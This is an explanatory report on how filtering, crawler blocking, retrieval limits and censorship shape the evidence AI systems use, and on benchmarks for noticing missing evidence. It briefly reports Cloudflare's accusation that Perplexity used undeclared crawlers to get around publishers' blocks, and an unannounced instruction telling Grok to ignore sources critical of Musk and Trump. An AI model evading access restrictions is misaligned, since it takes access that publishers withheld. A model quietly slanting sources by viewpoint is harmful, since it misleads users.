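Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found a much smaller effect in an automated fact-checking system. The system has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for real text that resembles it. Using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 claims, they asked for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and ran a separate search for each kind of article.

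The searches returned noticeably different evidence. For any two searches, between 42% and 56% of the documents found by either were found by both. The system's verdicts changed little. With supportive articles, the share of claims it marked as supported rose from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the share it marked as refuted fell by the same amount. The other articles changed no category by more than 0.8 percentage points.

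These totals could hide larger changes. If 40 verdicts had switched from "refuted" to "supported" and 40 others had switched the other way, the shares would have stayed the same. The intervention was also weaker than it appears, because the model refused to write at least one supportive article for 94 of the 500 claims.

This result is still compatible with the experiments in which selection had a large effect. Usman chose posts for their conclusions, whereas Bakke and Heggelund changed the search text. A search for evidence that 5G causes COVID-19 may find different pages from a search for evidence against it, but most reliable pages will reject the claim. Replacing half of the documents does little if the new ones report the same facts. Bakke and Heggelund suggest a similar explanation, and also that the system may rely on a few key pieces of evidence that every search found.

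The type of question probably matters too. Most of their claims had a definite answer that one good document might establish, while a choice between office and remote work depends on how someone weighs many partial arguments. But selection can also affect answers to factual questions. On health questions with known answers, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that models' accuracy depended on both the quality of the documents they retrieved and the wording of the question. A question that assumed the wrong answer often outweighed helpful documents.

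## Sources that block AI systems or disappear from them

A search service can only balance the pages it can fetch. Many publishers now block AI companies from their pages, and other sources disappear because a product changed or nobody maintains them any more. These changes act as a filter if the sources that disappear differ from those that remain, even though nobody designs them as one.

### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

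*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites. Both labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for factual reporting and political bias. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023.

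Reputable sites barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, more often than any other crawler. By May 2025, 52.5% of them barred it, compared with 4.8% of misinformation sites. At those rates, misinformation sites would make up 24% of the sites still open to GPTBot, up from 13% of the full sample. These percentages don't account for how much each site publishes, and the researchers did not check whether crawlers obeyed the restrictions or what ended up in any model's training data.

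The gap also depends on how a site blocks. Some servers refuse any visitor that identifies itself as a certain crawler, regardless of their robots.txt file. When the researchers visited under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block them. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than they appear from their robots.txt files.

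### How the remaining pool changes

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined MBFC's ratings with archived robots.txt files and monthly traffic estimates from the analytics company SEMrush. They counted a site as blocking an AI platform if it refused the crawlers that fetch pages for search or answers. Refusing only a training crawler didn't count, except at Google, where one robots.txt entry covers both uses.

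By the end, 3,224 sites had blocked at least one of five platforms at some point. ChatGPT had lost access to 2,613 sites, Perplexity to 2,331, Claude to 484 and Grok to 271. The ranges in the table cover all five platforms.

| Type of site | Share of all sites | Share of blocking sites |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47–96% |
| High or very high factual rating | 55% | 85–97% |
| Politically centrist or centre-left | 52% | 75–92% |
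| Smallest fifth by search traffic | 20% | 0–8% |

Zhou and colleagues calculated the average factual rating and political slant of the sites each platform could still reach. They weighted every site by its 2022 search traffic, so that only these departures could change the averages. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the average factual rating worsened by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the average slant moved to the right. Both averages hardly changed for Gemini, and they stayed fairly stable for Claude and Grok because few sites had blocked either platform.

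They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use. The index is the sum of the squares of each site's share of the traffic, multiplied by 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sites that would be just as concentrated. The index rose more for the pools open to ChatGPT and Gemini than for the pool open to Perplexity.

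### What a block does to a site's visitors

Because publishers blocked Perplexity at different times, Zhou and colleagues could compare the change in referrals (visits that start with a click on a link in Perplexity) at each site that blocked it with the change over the same months at sites that hadn't. They needed this comparison because a publisher might lose visitors after a block for unrelated reasons.

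Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000 referrals a month before it blocks AI systems and 600 afterwards, while sites that stay open go from 1,000 to 1,150. Without the block, the newspaper would presumably have reached 1,150 too. The block therefore reduced its monthly referrals by 550, or 48% of 1,150, although its count fell by only 40%.

Three versions of this method estimate the real loss at 46% to 48%. Referrals to the two groups of sites had moved in parallel before the blocks, which makes the comparison more believable. The comparison could still mislead if publishers tended to make another change in the same month as the block, such as putting up a paywall.

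The researchers also found that when an additional 10% of a site's peers of similar size (weighted by traffic) blocked Perplexity, the site's own referrals rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% for peers with similar factual ratings and 4% for peers with a similar political slant. The largest publishers accounted for almost all of the effect among peers of similar size.

The 52% effect looks too large to be displaced traffic alone. If sites with a tenth of the traffic lose half of their referrals, and the other sites share the lost referrals in proportion to their size, each gains only about 5%. Perplexity may also have been growing fastest among large publishers during the months when many of them blocked it. The effect disappeared when the sites' ratings were shuffled at random, which is evidence against a fluke but not against faster growth among large publishers as an explanation.

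### AI platforms still favour more factual sites

Despite these departures, AI platforms sent people to more factual sites than ordinary search did. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' figures for referrals in 2025, with the two AI platforms at the extremes. Factual scores run from 0 (best) to 10, and slant scores run from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| | Ordinary search | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
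| Factual score | 2.50 | 2.18 | 1.68 |
| Slant | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| HHI | 57 | 166 | 475 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized sites | 175 | 60 | 21 |

Claude leaned furthest left, at −0.72, which is still close to the centre of the scale. The better factual scores for AI referrals come partly from a different mix of sources. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of AI referrals but 1.7% of those from ordinary search, while newspapers received 6% to 13% of AI referrals and 23.6% of those from search. People may bring more academic questions to chatbots, in which case the scores are of little use for comparing how a chatbot and a search engine would answer the same question about the news.

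Blocking explains little of the concentration in Perplexity's referrals. The concentration index for those referrals rose from about 260 to 590, while the pool of sources Perplexity could reach became only slightly more concentrated. Most of the rise must therefore come from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users click.

SEMrush's traffic figures are estimates. Both this study and the robots.txt comparison rely on MBFC to judge which sites are reliable, so neither can confirm the other's ratings. Referrals are also a poor guide to the accuracy of answers, since a chatbot can read a page that nobody clicks on.

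Other data support the finding on concentration. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) measured citations instead of clicks and found them 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as the outlets' overall traffic. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), citations also went mostly to a few outlets, and low-credibility outlets rarely appeared.

### Why publishers block

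Losing half of their visitors from Perplexity would barely reduce most publishers' traffic, because AI referrals are a small part of it, and AI answers may take away many more visits than they bring. According to *Revealed* (2026), a press release from the British think tank IPPR, people are almost half as likely to click on a news link when Google shows an AI Overview. Publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. A newspaper that pays reporters out of advertising and subscriptions can't keep doing so if readers get the story elsewhere, and then AI systems lose the reporting too.

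Publishers also worry about their reputation, because a reader may blame the outlet named beside an AI assistant's mistake. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters, found that AI assistants routinely misrepresented news stories.

Some sites are restricting human visitors as well as crawlers. In October 2026 Reddit said it would become a mainly logged-in service. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Reddit wants to stop bots from copying its posts and to sell better-targeted advertising. Visitors who arrive from a search engine will still be able to read the page they clicked on.

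Blocking AI systems also lets a publisher charge for access to its work. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 content licences signed between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth over $250 million. A local paper has much less bargaining power. It can give its work away or withhold it, and withholding it may make little difference to an AI company.

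### Do blocked outlets vanish from the answers?

The BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, blocks several AI companies. IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC once. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which licenses its content to OpenAI, in 58% of its answers.

The licence may have helped, but Gemini also cited the *Guardian* more than any other outlet, in 53% of answers, and a deal with OpenAI can't explain that. The BBC's absence might have helped the *Guardian* in both systems. With only 100 queries, all written by another AI model, the experiment can't separate these causes.

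Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers despite the block. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they would respect it too.

An AI system can also reach blocked text through a copy on another site. In tests from February 2025, CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article through a copy on Yahoo News, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. A licence did not ensure that ChatGPT could identify a publisher's articles either. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's search crawler and had a licensing deal through its owner, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from its articles.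 The chatbots tested are now old, so the failure rates probably no longer hold.

Losing a source needn't make answers much worse if other outlets carry the same facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, based on BBC stories published the same day. Three of the chatbots almost never cited the BBC, but five of the six answered at least 85% of the questions correctly. The exception was GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

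The multiple-choice format inflated the chatbots' scores, which fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The BBC also covers many stories that other outlets cover. The chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and cited English Wikipedia more often there than any Hindi news outlet. An exclusive investigation or a small town's only newspaper would be even harder to replace.

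### Invisible source skew

Publishers' blocks are public, so outsiders can count them. *Invisible Source Skew* (August 2026), by the law professor Kate Klonick and the researcher Renée DiResta, describes changes that are much harder to see. The title is their name for the way AI companies' routine product decisions, each of which may be sensible on its own, gradually shape the information people receive. They give three cases, which involve retrieval, a source that goes stale and training data.

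**Reddit.** Promptwatch, a company that sells data on how often AI systems cite its clients, found that Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from July 18 to August 7, 2026. From August 14 to 17 it supplied 0.52%, a fall of 86%. Reddit had a licence with OpenAI, so such a deal evidently doesn't guarantee a source a place in the answers.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why ChatGPT's citations of Reddit dropped. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background searches directed at particular websites rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that the steeper fall in citations came six days later. The programmer Simon Willison looked for a new instruction against Reddit in ChatGPT's hidden prompt and reported finding none (Willison, 2026).

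The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit may be smaller than it looks. Promptwatch called the size provisional because it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Over the same period, Promptwatch recorded much smaller falls in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%). ChatGPT can still rely heavily on Reddit for some questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes one answer in which six of the eight citations went to a single Reddit forum.

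xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. Klonick and DiResta report that it seems not to have updated any articles since April 24, 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were stuck in review. Its articles still described SpaceX as a company that had not gone public. One analysis estimated that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. That number is hard to judge without a total for comparison, and many of the citations may concern facts that haven't changed. But a page that is no longer being updated looks the same as one that hasn't needed correction.

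On August 14, 2026, the bankrupt Spirit Airlines named Google the winner of an auction for its internal data, with a $10 million bid. The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, and Google promised to have personal information removed. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and the flight attendants' union had objected.

They worry about a selection effect. A working company won't sell its emails to an AI developer, but a bankrupt one may have to, so models could learn how businesses operate mainly from businesses that failed. This is the most speculative of the three cases. Nobody knows how Google would use the data, and adding one airline's records to a large training set doesn't remove anything else from it. The emails would mislead a model only if it treated Spirit as typical.

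### Paying for access and showing what is missing

Britain's competition regulator proposed in January 2026 that publishers should be able to keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving Google's search results, and Google has since added such a control. This is fair to publishers, who previously had to choose between losing readers and letting Google's AI use their work for free. But if careful newspapers use the control and misinformation sites don't, the sources left for AI Overviews will be less reliable.

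Payment could bring those newspapers back. IPPR wants publishers to negotiate licences collectively, so that small and local outlets get deals as well. That would give AI systems permission to read more sources, but the *Chronicle* and Reddit cases suggest that the systems wouldn't necessarily read them.

*Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes another option, which is to charge for each page a crawler fetches. A small site could do this without negotiating a contract. But per-page charges would give AI companies a reason to prefer free pages, and propagandists will always offer theirs for free. A flat fee avoids this because, once a company has paid it, reading another article costs nothing extra.

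IPPR also proposes "nutrition labels" showing users where an AI system's news comes from, and public funding for an AI news service led by the BBC. If a label listed only the sources used, ChatGPT's users would have seen the *Guardian* but not learned that the BBC was missing, so it would be more useful to list the major outlets the system couldn't open as well. OpenAI could also publish each site's share of citations every month, which would have shown within weeks whether Reddit's share had really fallen.

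## Whether a model can notice what it was not shown

When a system lacks evidence on a matter, the lack is a known gap if the system has some sign of it and a blind spot if it has none. The Icelandic archive had many known gaps, and the AI system that searched it often replied that it didn't have enough information. In the supplement example, the safety screen created a blind spot when it removed the only page about liver damage, because nothing in the other nine pages suggested that anyone had ever raised the subject.

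*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a blind spot in a working research agent. A user asks it to search an archive for one year's records. The database holds 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returns at most 20, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". The agent reviews those 20 and moves on. A second model that checked the answer against the tool's output would find no mistake, because the output doesn't include the real total.

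To handle missing evidence, a model must notice that something is missing, estimate what it contained, and decline to answer when the remaining evidence isn't enough. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures separately how often a model detects that a question lacks necessary information and how often it declines to answer.

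### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple form of noticing. A model is given a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and is asked to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tests use poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from GitHub. Answers are scored by F1, which falls if the model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there.

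| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

A simple program could get a perfect score by comparing the two versions line by line. The models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Deletions were harder to find when there were fewer of them.

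Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token a language model writes. Attention can select an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to select. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, since a marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader.

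Claude Sonnet 4, a somewhat newer model, did much better in a rerun for *Croissant Tasks* (2026), scoring 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes it scored only 23% or 45%, depending on the prompt, because it found at least 93% of the deleted lines but listed 13 to 26 lines per document, when fewer than four were missing on average. The researchers got these scores only after splitting the work into small batches and rerunning the faulty ones. Their first attempt scored between 59% and 71% overall.

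Even a perfect score on this test would be weak evidence that a model can notice what a filter has removed. The test provides both the original document and the edited one, while a model reading filtered text has only the edited version.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI "scribes" to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Developers often check the notes with a "judge", a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

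Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in 202. They tested eight versions of a judge and measured how often each gave the flawed copy a lower score than the correct note, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve a rate of 50%. The judges' rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for omissions. When a judge was given a single note, as it would be in a hospital, no version flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than correct ones.

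Markers can't help here, because whoever places them would already have to know what was missing. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and having software optimise the prompt didn't produce a usable judge either. Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the judge list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, but it needed more room to reason than the eight original judges had.

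This method replaces one question about what is absent with several about what is present. But it needs a transcript, and a model that reads nine web pages about a supplement has nothing comparable. The operator could instead give the model a checklist of topics to look for, covering benefits, doses, side effects and interactions with other medicines. That would expose the missing page on liver damage, but only because someone had thought to include side effects.

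Models that review answer keys also have difficulty noticing what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A reviewer can challenge an item it sees on the page, but it has to think of a missing item on its own.

### Treating a partial list as complete

A claim's absence from a source is sometimes good evidence that it is false. If a conference's full index has no paper with "calibrated retrieval" in its title, no such paper appeared there. If the same titles come from the top 20 results of a keyword search, the right answer is "unknown". In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell these cases apart. They kept the question and listed facts the same and changed only what the text indicated about the list's coverage.

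Without special instructions, the models often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown". Qwen3.5-9B did so 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41% and Gemma 4 12B 76%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. In those cases, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered "unknown" 25% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 13% and Gemma 4 12B 0%.

Telling a model to be cautious mostly exchanged one error for another. When Min and colleagues told Qwen to default to "unknown", its false "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. The models did much better when the text stated whether the list was complete and the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then got both versions of a question right at least 95% of the time. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may infer more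 from the type of source. But the result suggests that a search tool should report how much it searched.

### Estimating what the missing evidence says

A reader who knows the rates at which a filter passes each kind of document can correct for them by dividing. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, extend this idea to "deep research" agents, which carry out a series of searches and write a cited report. These agents are harder to correct because the first documents they read influence what they search for next and when they stop. The method, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction, has four steps:

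1. *Fix the candidate pool.* The auditor lists all *N* documents before the search. Each has a score from −1 (strongly against the claim) to 1 (strongly in favour), and the aim is to estimate the average score of the whole pool.
2. *Predict every score.* A separate model predicts each document's score from information available before the search. The average of these predictions is *m̄*.
3. *Log the probabilities.* In each round *t* of the search, the software records the probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub> that the agent would choose the document it did choose, and the probability *s*<sub>*t*</sub> that the search would get as far as that round.
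4. *Correct the prediction.* For each document the agent reads, the auditor takes the difference between its real score *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> and its predicted score *m*<sub>*t*</sub>, and gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to reach.

With at most *K* rounds, the estimate is:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> − *m*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (*N* × *p*<sub>*t*</sub> × *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

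Suppose a pool has two favourable documents that score 1 and two unfavourable ones that score −1, so the true average is 0. The predictions are all 0, and the agent reads only one document. It chooses each favourable document with probability 0.4 and each unfavourable one with probability 0.1. Over many searches, the average result is 0.6 without correction. With correction, a favourable document gives 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and an unfavourable one gives −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The agent reads a favourable document 80% of the time, so the corrected results average 0.

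But no single search in this example gives an answer near 0, and −2.5 isn't a possible average. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep only part of the correction, usually about half, and cut off any result outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes individual estimates steadier, but they are no longer exactly right on average.

They tested the method on 200 medical questions from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. They also tested it on 36 debate questions with a publicly available agent, Open Deep Research. To see how much document order mattered, they put the supporting documents first in some runs and the opposing documents first in others.

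| | Average error | Change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews, documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Systematic reviews, corrected | 0.158 (9.2% lower) | 0.148 (39.4% lower) |
| Public agent, documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Public agent, corrected | 0.229 (60.1% lower) | 0.075 (87.2% lower) |

Most of the improvement on the public agent came from the predictions. Used alone, they had an average error of 0.240, only slightly worse than the full method, and they don't depend on the order. On the systematic reviews, the predictions alone did worse than a plain average of the documents read, so more of the improvement there came from the correction. Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one adjusted to be equally accurate. Their method was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 settings, with no detectable difference in the other 18.

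A corrected estimate can't show how much the search policy mattered. Suppose the pool average is 0.4, and an agent reads documents averaging 0.7 when supporting documents come first and 0.1 when opposing ones do. A perfect correction would turn both results into 0.4, removing the 0.6 difference that the ranking caused. Xiao and colleagues prove that the difference between corrected estimates is zero, on average, for any method that recovers the same pool average under every search policy. To measure the policy's effect, an auditor has to run the search under both policies and compare the uncorrected results. In 4,800 such runs, the differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the directly measured effects, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models.

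### Documents the agent could never reach

The correction needs every document to have some chance of selection. A hard filter violates this condition, and so does a reranker that always returns the same ten pages, because every other page then has a probability of zero. At best, the auditor can calculate a range. If a share *ρ* of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents have an average score of *A*, then:

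(1 − *ρ*) × *A* − *ρ* ≤ pool average ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × *A* + *ρ*

The lower limit assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper limit assumes that they all score 1. Suppose the readable documents average 0.4, a fairly clear result in favour.

| Share unreachable | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 40% | −0.16 | 0.64 |

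If 25% of the documents are unreachable, the pool as a whole must still favour the claim, but if 40% are unreachable, it could lean either way. The threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. Reading more of the reachable documents can't narrow the range of possible values, which is always 2*ρ* wide, where *ρ* is the unreachable share.

The limits are conservative, since a real filter is unlikely to block only documents at one extreme. But a model can't calculate them unless someone tells it how much is missing. The research agent that read 20 documents out of 4,772 had no value for *ρ* and would presumably have assumed it was zero.

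### Declining to answer

A model that can't estimate what is missing can still say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort was 4%.

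This rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, a model that answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest gives 6, so it misleads its users less often even though it has much less knowledge.

Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate skills. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. How models are trained and tested probably accounts for some of these differences. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

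These tests cover scattered facts that models happen to lack, while a pretraining filter removes knowledge of a particular subject. Rathi and Radford tested this more directly with a model trained on data from which medical content had been filtered. The model gave wrong answers without indicating that it lacked the knowledge, but extra training made it refuse more health questions than an unfiltered model did. Such training may not work when a model lacks only one fact in a subject it otherwise knows well.

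Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested the same behaviour in retrieval. They took 557 questions whose answers were in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then removed the passages with the answers. In one version, the search tool returned other passages with no notice of the removal. In another, it returned only a notice that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. In a third, the tool again gave no notice, but the researchers instructed the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. The table shows how often each agent declined to answer, averaged over two sets of questions.

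| Agent | Silent removal | Notice from the tool | Silent removal with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |

The notice cut the three weaker agents' wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still mostly answered from memory. With silent removal, these two models were right from memory on about 37% of the questions and gave wrong or hedged answers to about 46%. Answering from memory is reasonable for well-known facts from Wikipedia. But if a hospital limits an agent to approved guidelines and those guidelines don't cover a question, staff may get an answer from the agent's memory without realising it.

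A vaguer warning had almost no effect. When the tool returned the usual irrelevant passages with a note that confidence was low, Qwen3-8B and Haiku declined to answer 24% of the time on average, compared with 21% without the note. General warnings about ranking bias didn't reliably help either. The effective notice in *Search Engines Never Say No* replaced the passages, so the agent had no other text to answer from.

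An agent can also give more weight to a user's assurance than to a gap it could notice. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents had to decide whether to submit an action when a relevant record was missing. A requester's claim that someone had already checked the record affected their decisions more than the record's absence did.

### Checking a filter from outside

Since models often miss their own blind spots, the people who run a filter need other ways to find them. One way is a removal log, which lists each item the filter removed, with the date and the rule responsible. The log gives the count needed to calculate *ρ*, and it could show that a rule about poisons had removed a toxicologist's page. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) similarly recommends that a tool's limitations become "part of the agent's evidence state". But a log can't include pages that never reached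 the filter, such as those a publisher kept from the crawler. Someone would also have to read the removed pages to learn what they concluded. A public log of dangerous material could help attackers find it, so a developer might publish only the number of removals in each subject.

A visible placeholder gives the model some of this information while it answers. In the experiments for *Who Verifies the Tools?*, adding the missing information to a tool's output, such as the true number of results, reduced agents' unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. A filter can report missing information more reliably than a search engine because it can count its own removals, while a search engine has to estimate whether its results contain the answer. When Chandradevan and colleagues limited false alarms to about 5% of answerable questions, a simple detector caught only 16% of failed searches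 on one set of questions and 37% on the other. Still, a placeholder doesn't show which side the missing pages favoured, and some models may ignore it.

People can estimate what a filter has removed by auditing a random sample of the blocked documents, judging what each one concluded and whether it deserved removal. Suppose conclusions are scored from −1 to 1, 40% of a pool is blocked, and the readable documents average 0.4. Without an audit, the average for the whole pool could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.64. If a random sample of the blocked documents averages −0.2, the estimate for the whole pool is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.16, subject to sampling error.

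Small samples easily miss rare mistakes. If one blocked page in a thousand contains a vital warning, a random sample of 400 blocked pages has a 67% chance of including none of them. The auditor should also sample the pages the filter let through, because an audit of blocked pages can't find harmful ones that the filter missed.

None of these checks measures how a filter changes a system's answers. The operator can measure this by asking the same questions with the filter on and off. Each version needs several runs because a model's behaviour varies. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their paired searches three times, the effect of document selection was fairly consistent, but the effect of the stopping rule hardly repeated. A paired run shows whether answers differ but not which is right, and it covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

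Pretraining filters are much more expensive to test this way, because the developer has to train two models, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Well-chosen questions make such a test more informative. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) studies models after "unlearning", a process meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. The researchers generated questions on subjects close to the removed material, then discarded any that were answerable from the removed material. A model that fails the remaining questions has probably lost something its developers meant to keep.

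Paired runs can test only the filters that the operator controls. A search company can switch off its own safety screen but not a newspaper's paywall, so both versions of the system would lack the newspaper's articles.

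## Censorship and its effects on AI models

Government censorship filters what an AI system can read, and AI companies can't switch it off. If a state punishes people for writing about a massacre, fewer pages about it exist for crawlers to collect.

### What separates censorship from curation

Censorship is the use of power over what other people may say or read to suppress material because of its ideas or the trouble it could cause those in charge. Leaving material out is not always censorship. Every library leaves out most books, and this counts as curation partly because readers can go to another library.

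| | Spam filter | Ban on weapons instructions | State list of forbidden topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Keeping out junk | Preventing deaths | Protecting the government from criticism |
| Who imposes it? | The company running the service | A developer or a legislature | The state, with penalties |
| Does it target viewpoints? | No | No | Yes |
| Can people get the material elsewhere? | Usually | With difficulty, by design | Often only by evading the rules |
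| Can people see and contest it? | In email, yes; in training data, rarely | The policy is often public, the removed items rarely | Rarely |

The easiest question to test is whether a filter discriminates by viewpoint. The test is to imagine a removed item with the opposite conclusion and ask whether the filter would still remove it. A weapons filter would remove a nerve agent recipe whether it appeared in a terrorist's manual or a pacifist's warning. A state's blocklist might remove an article saying that an election was rigged but keep one that praised the election. The weapons filter would become censorship if it expanded to cover arguments that the government should destroy its own stockpile.

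Aims are harder to judge. Censors usually claim to protect the public, and someone practising epistemic paternalism may sincerely believe it.

A filter can resemble censorship in some ways but not others. The instruction that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump was unannounced and targeted a viewpoint, but users could switch to another chatbot. A state can remove that option by applying its blocklist to every service in the country.

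### How people respond to censorship

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides online censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they write or read. Friction means making information slower or less convenient to get, which Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* compares to a tax. Flooding means publishing so much other material that it distracts readers or dilutes what the government dislikes. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Farrell that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

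China uses different censorship methods on different people, according to New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*. Friction and flooding are enough to deter most people, who are busy and have little interest in politics. Journalists and activists who get past these barriers may face punishment. The two groups end up with very different information, which makes it harder for them to act together.

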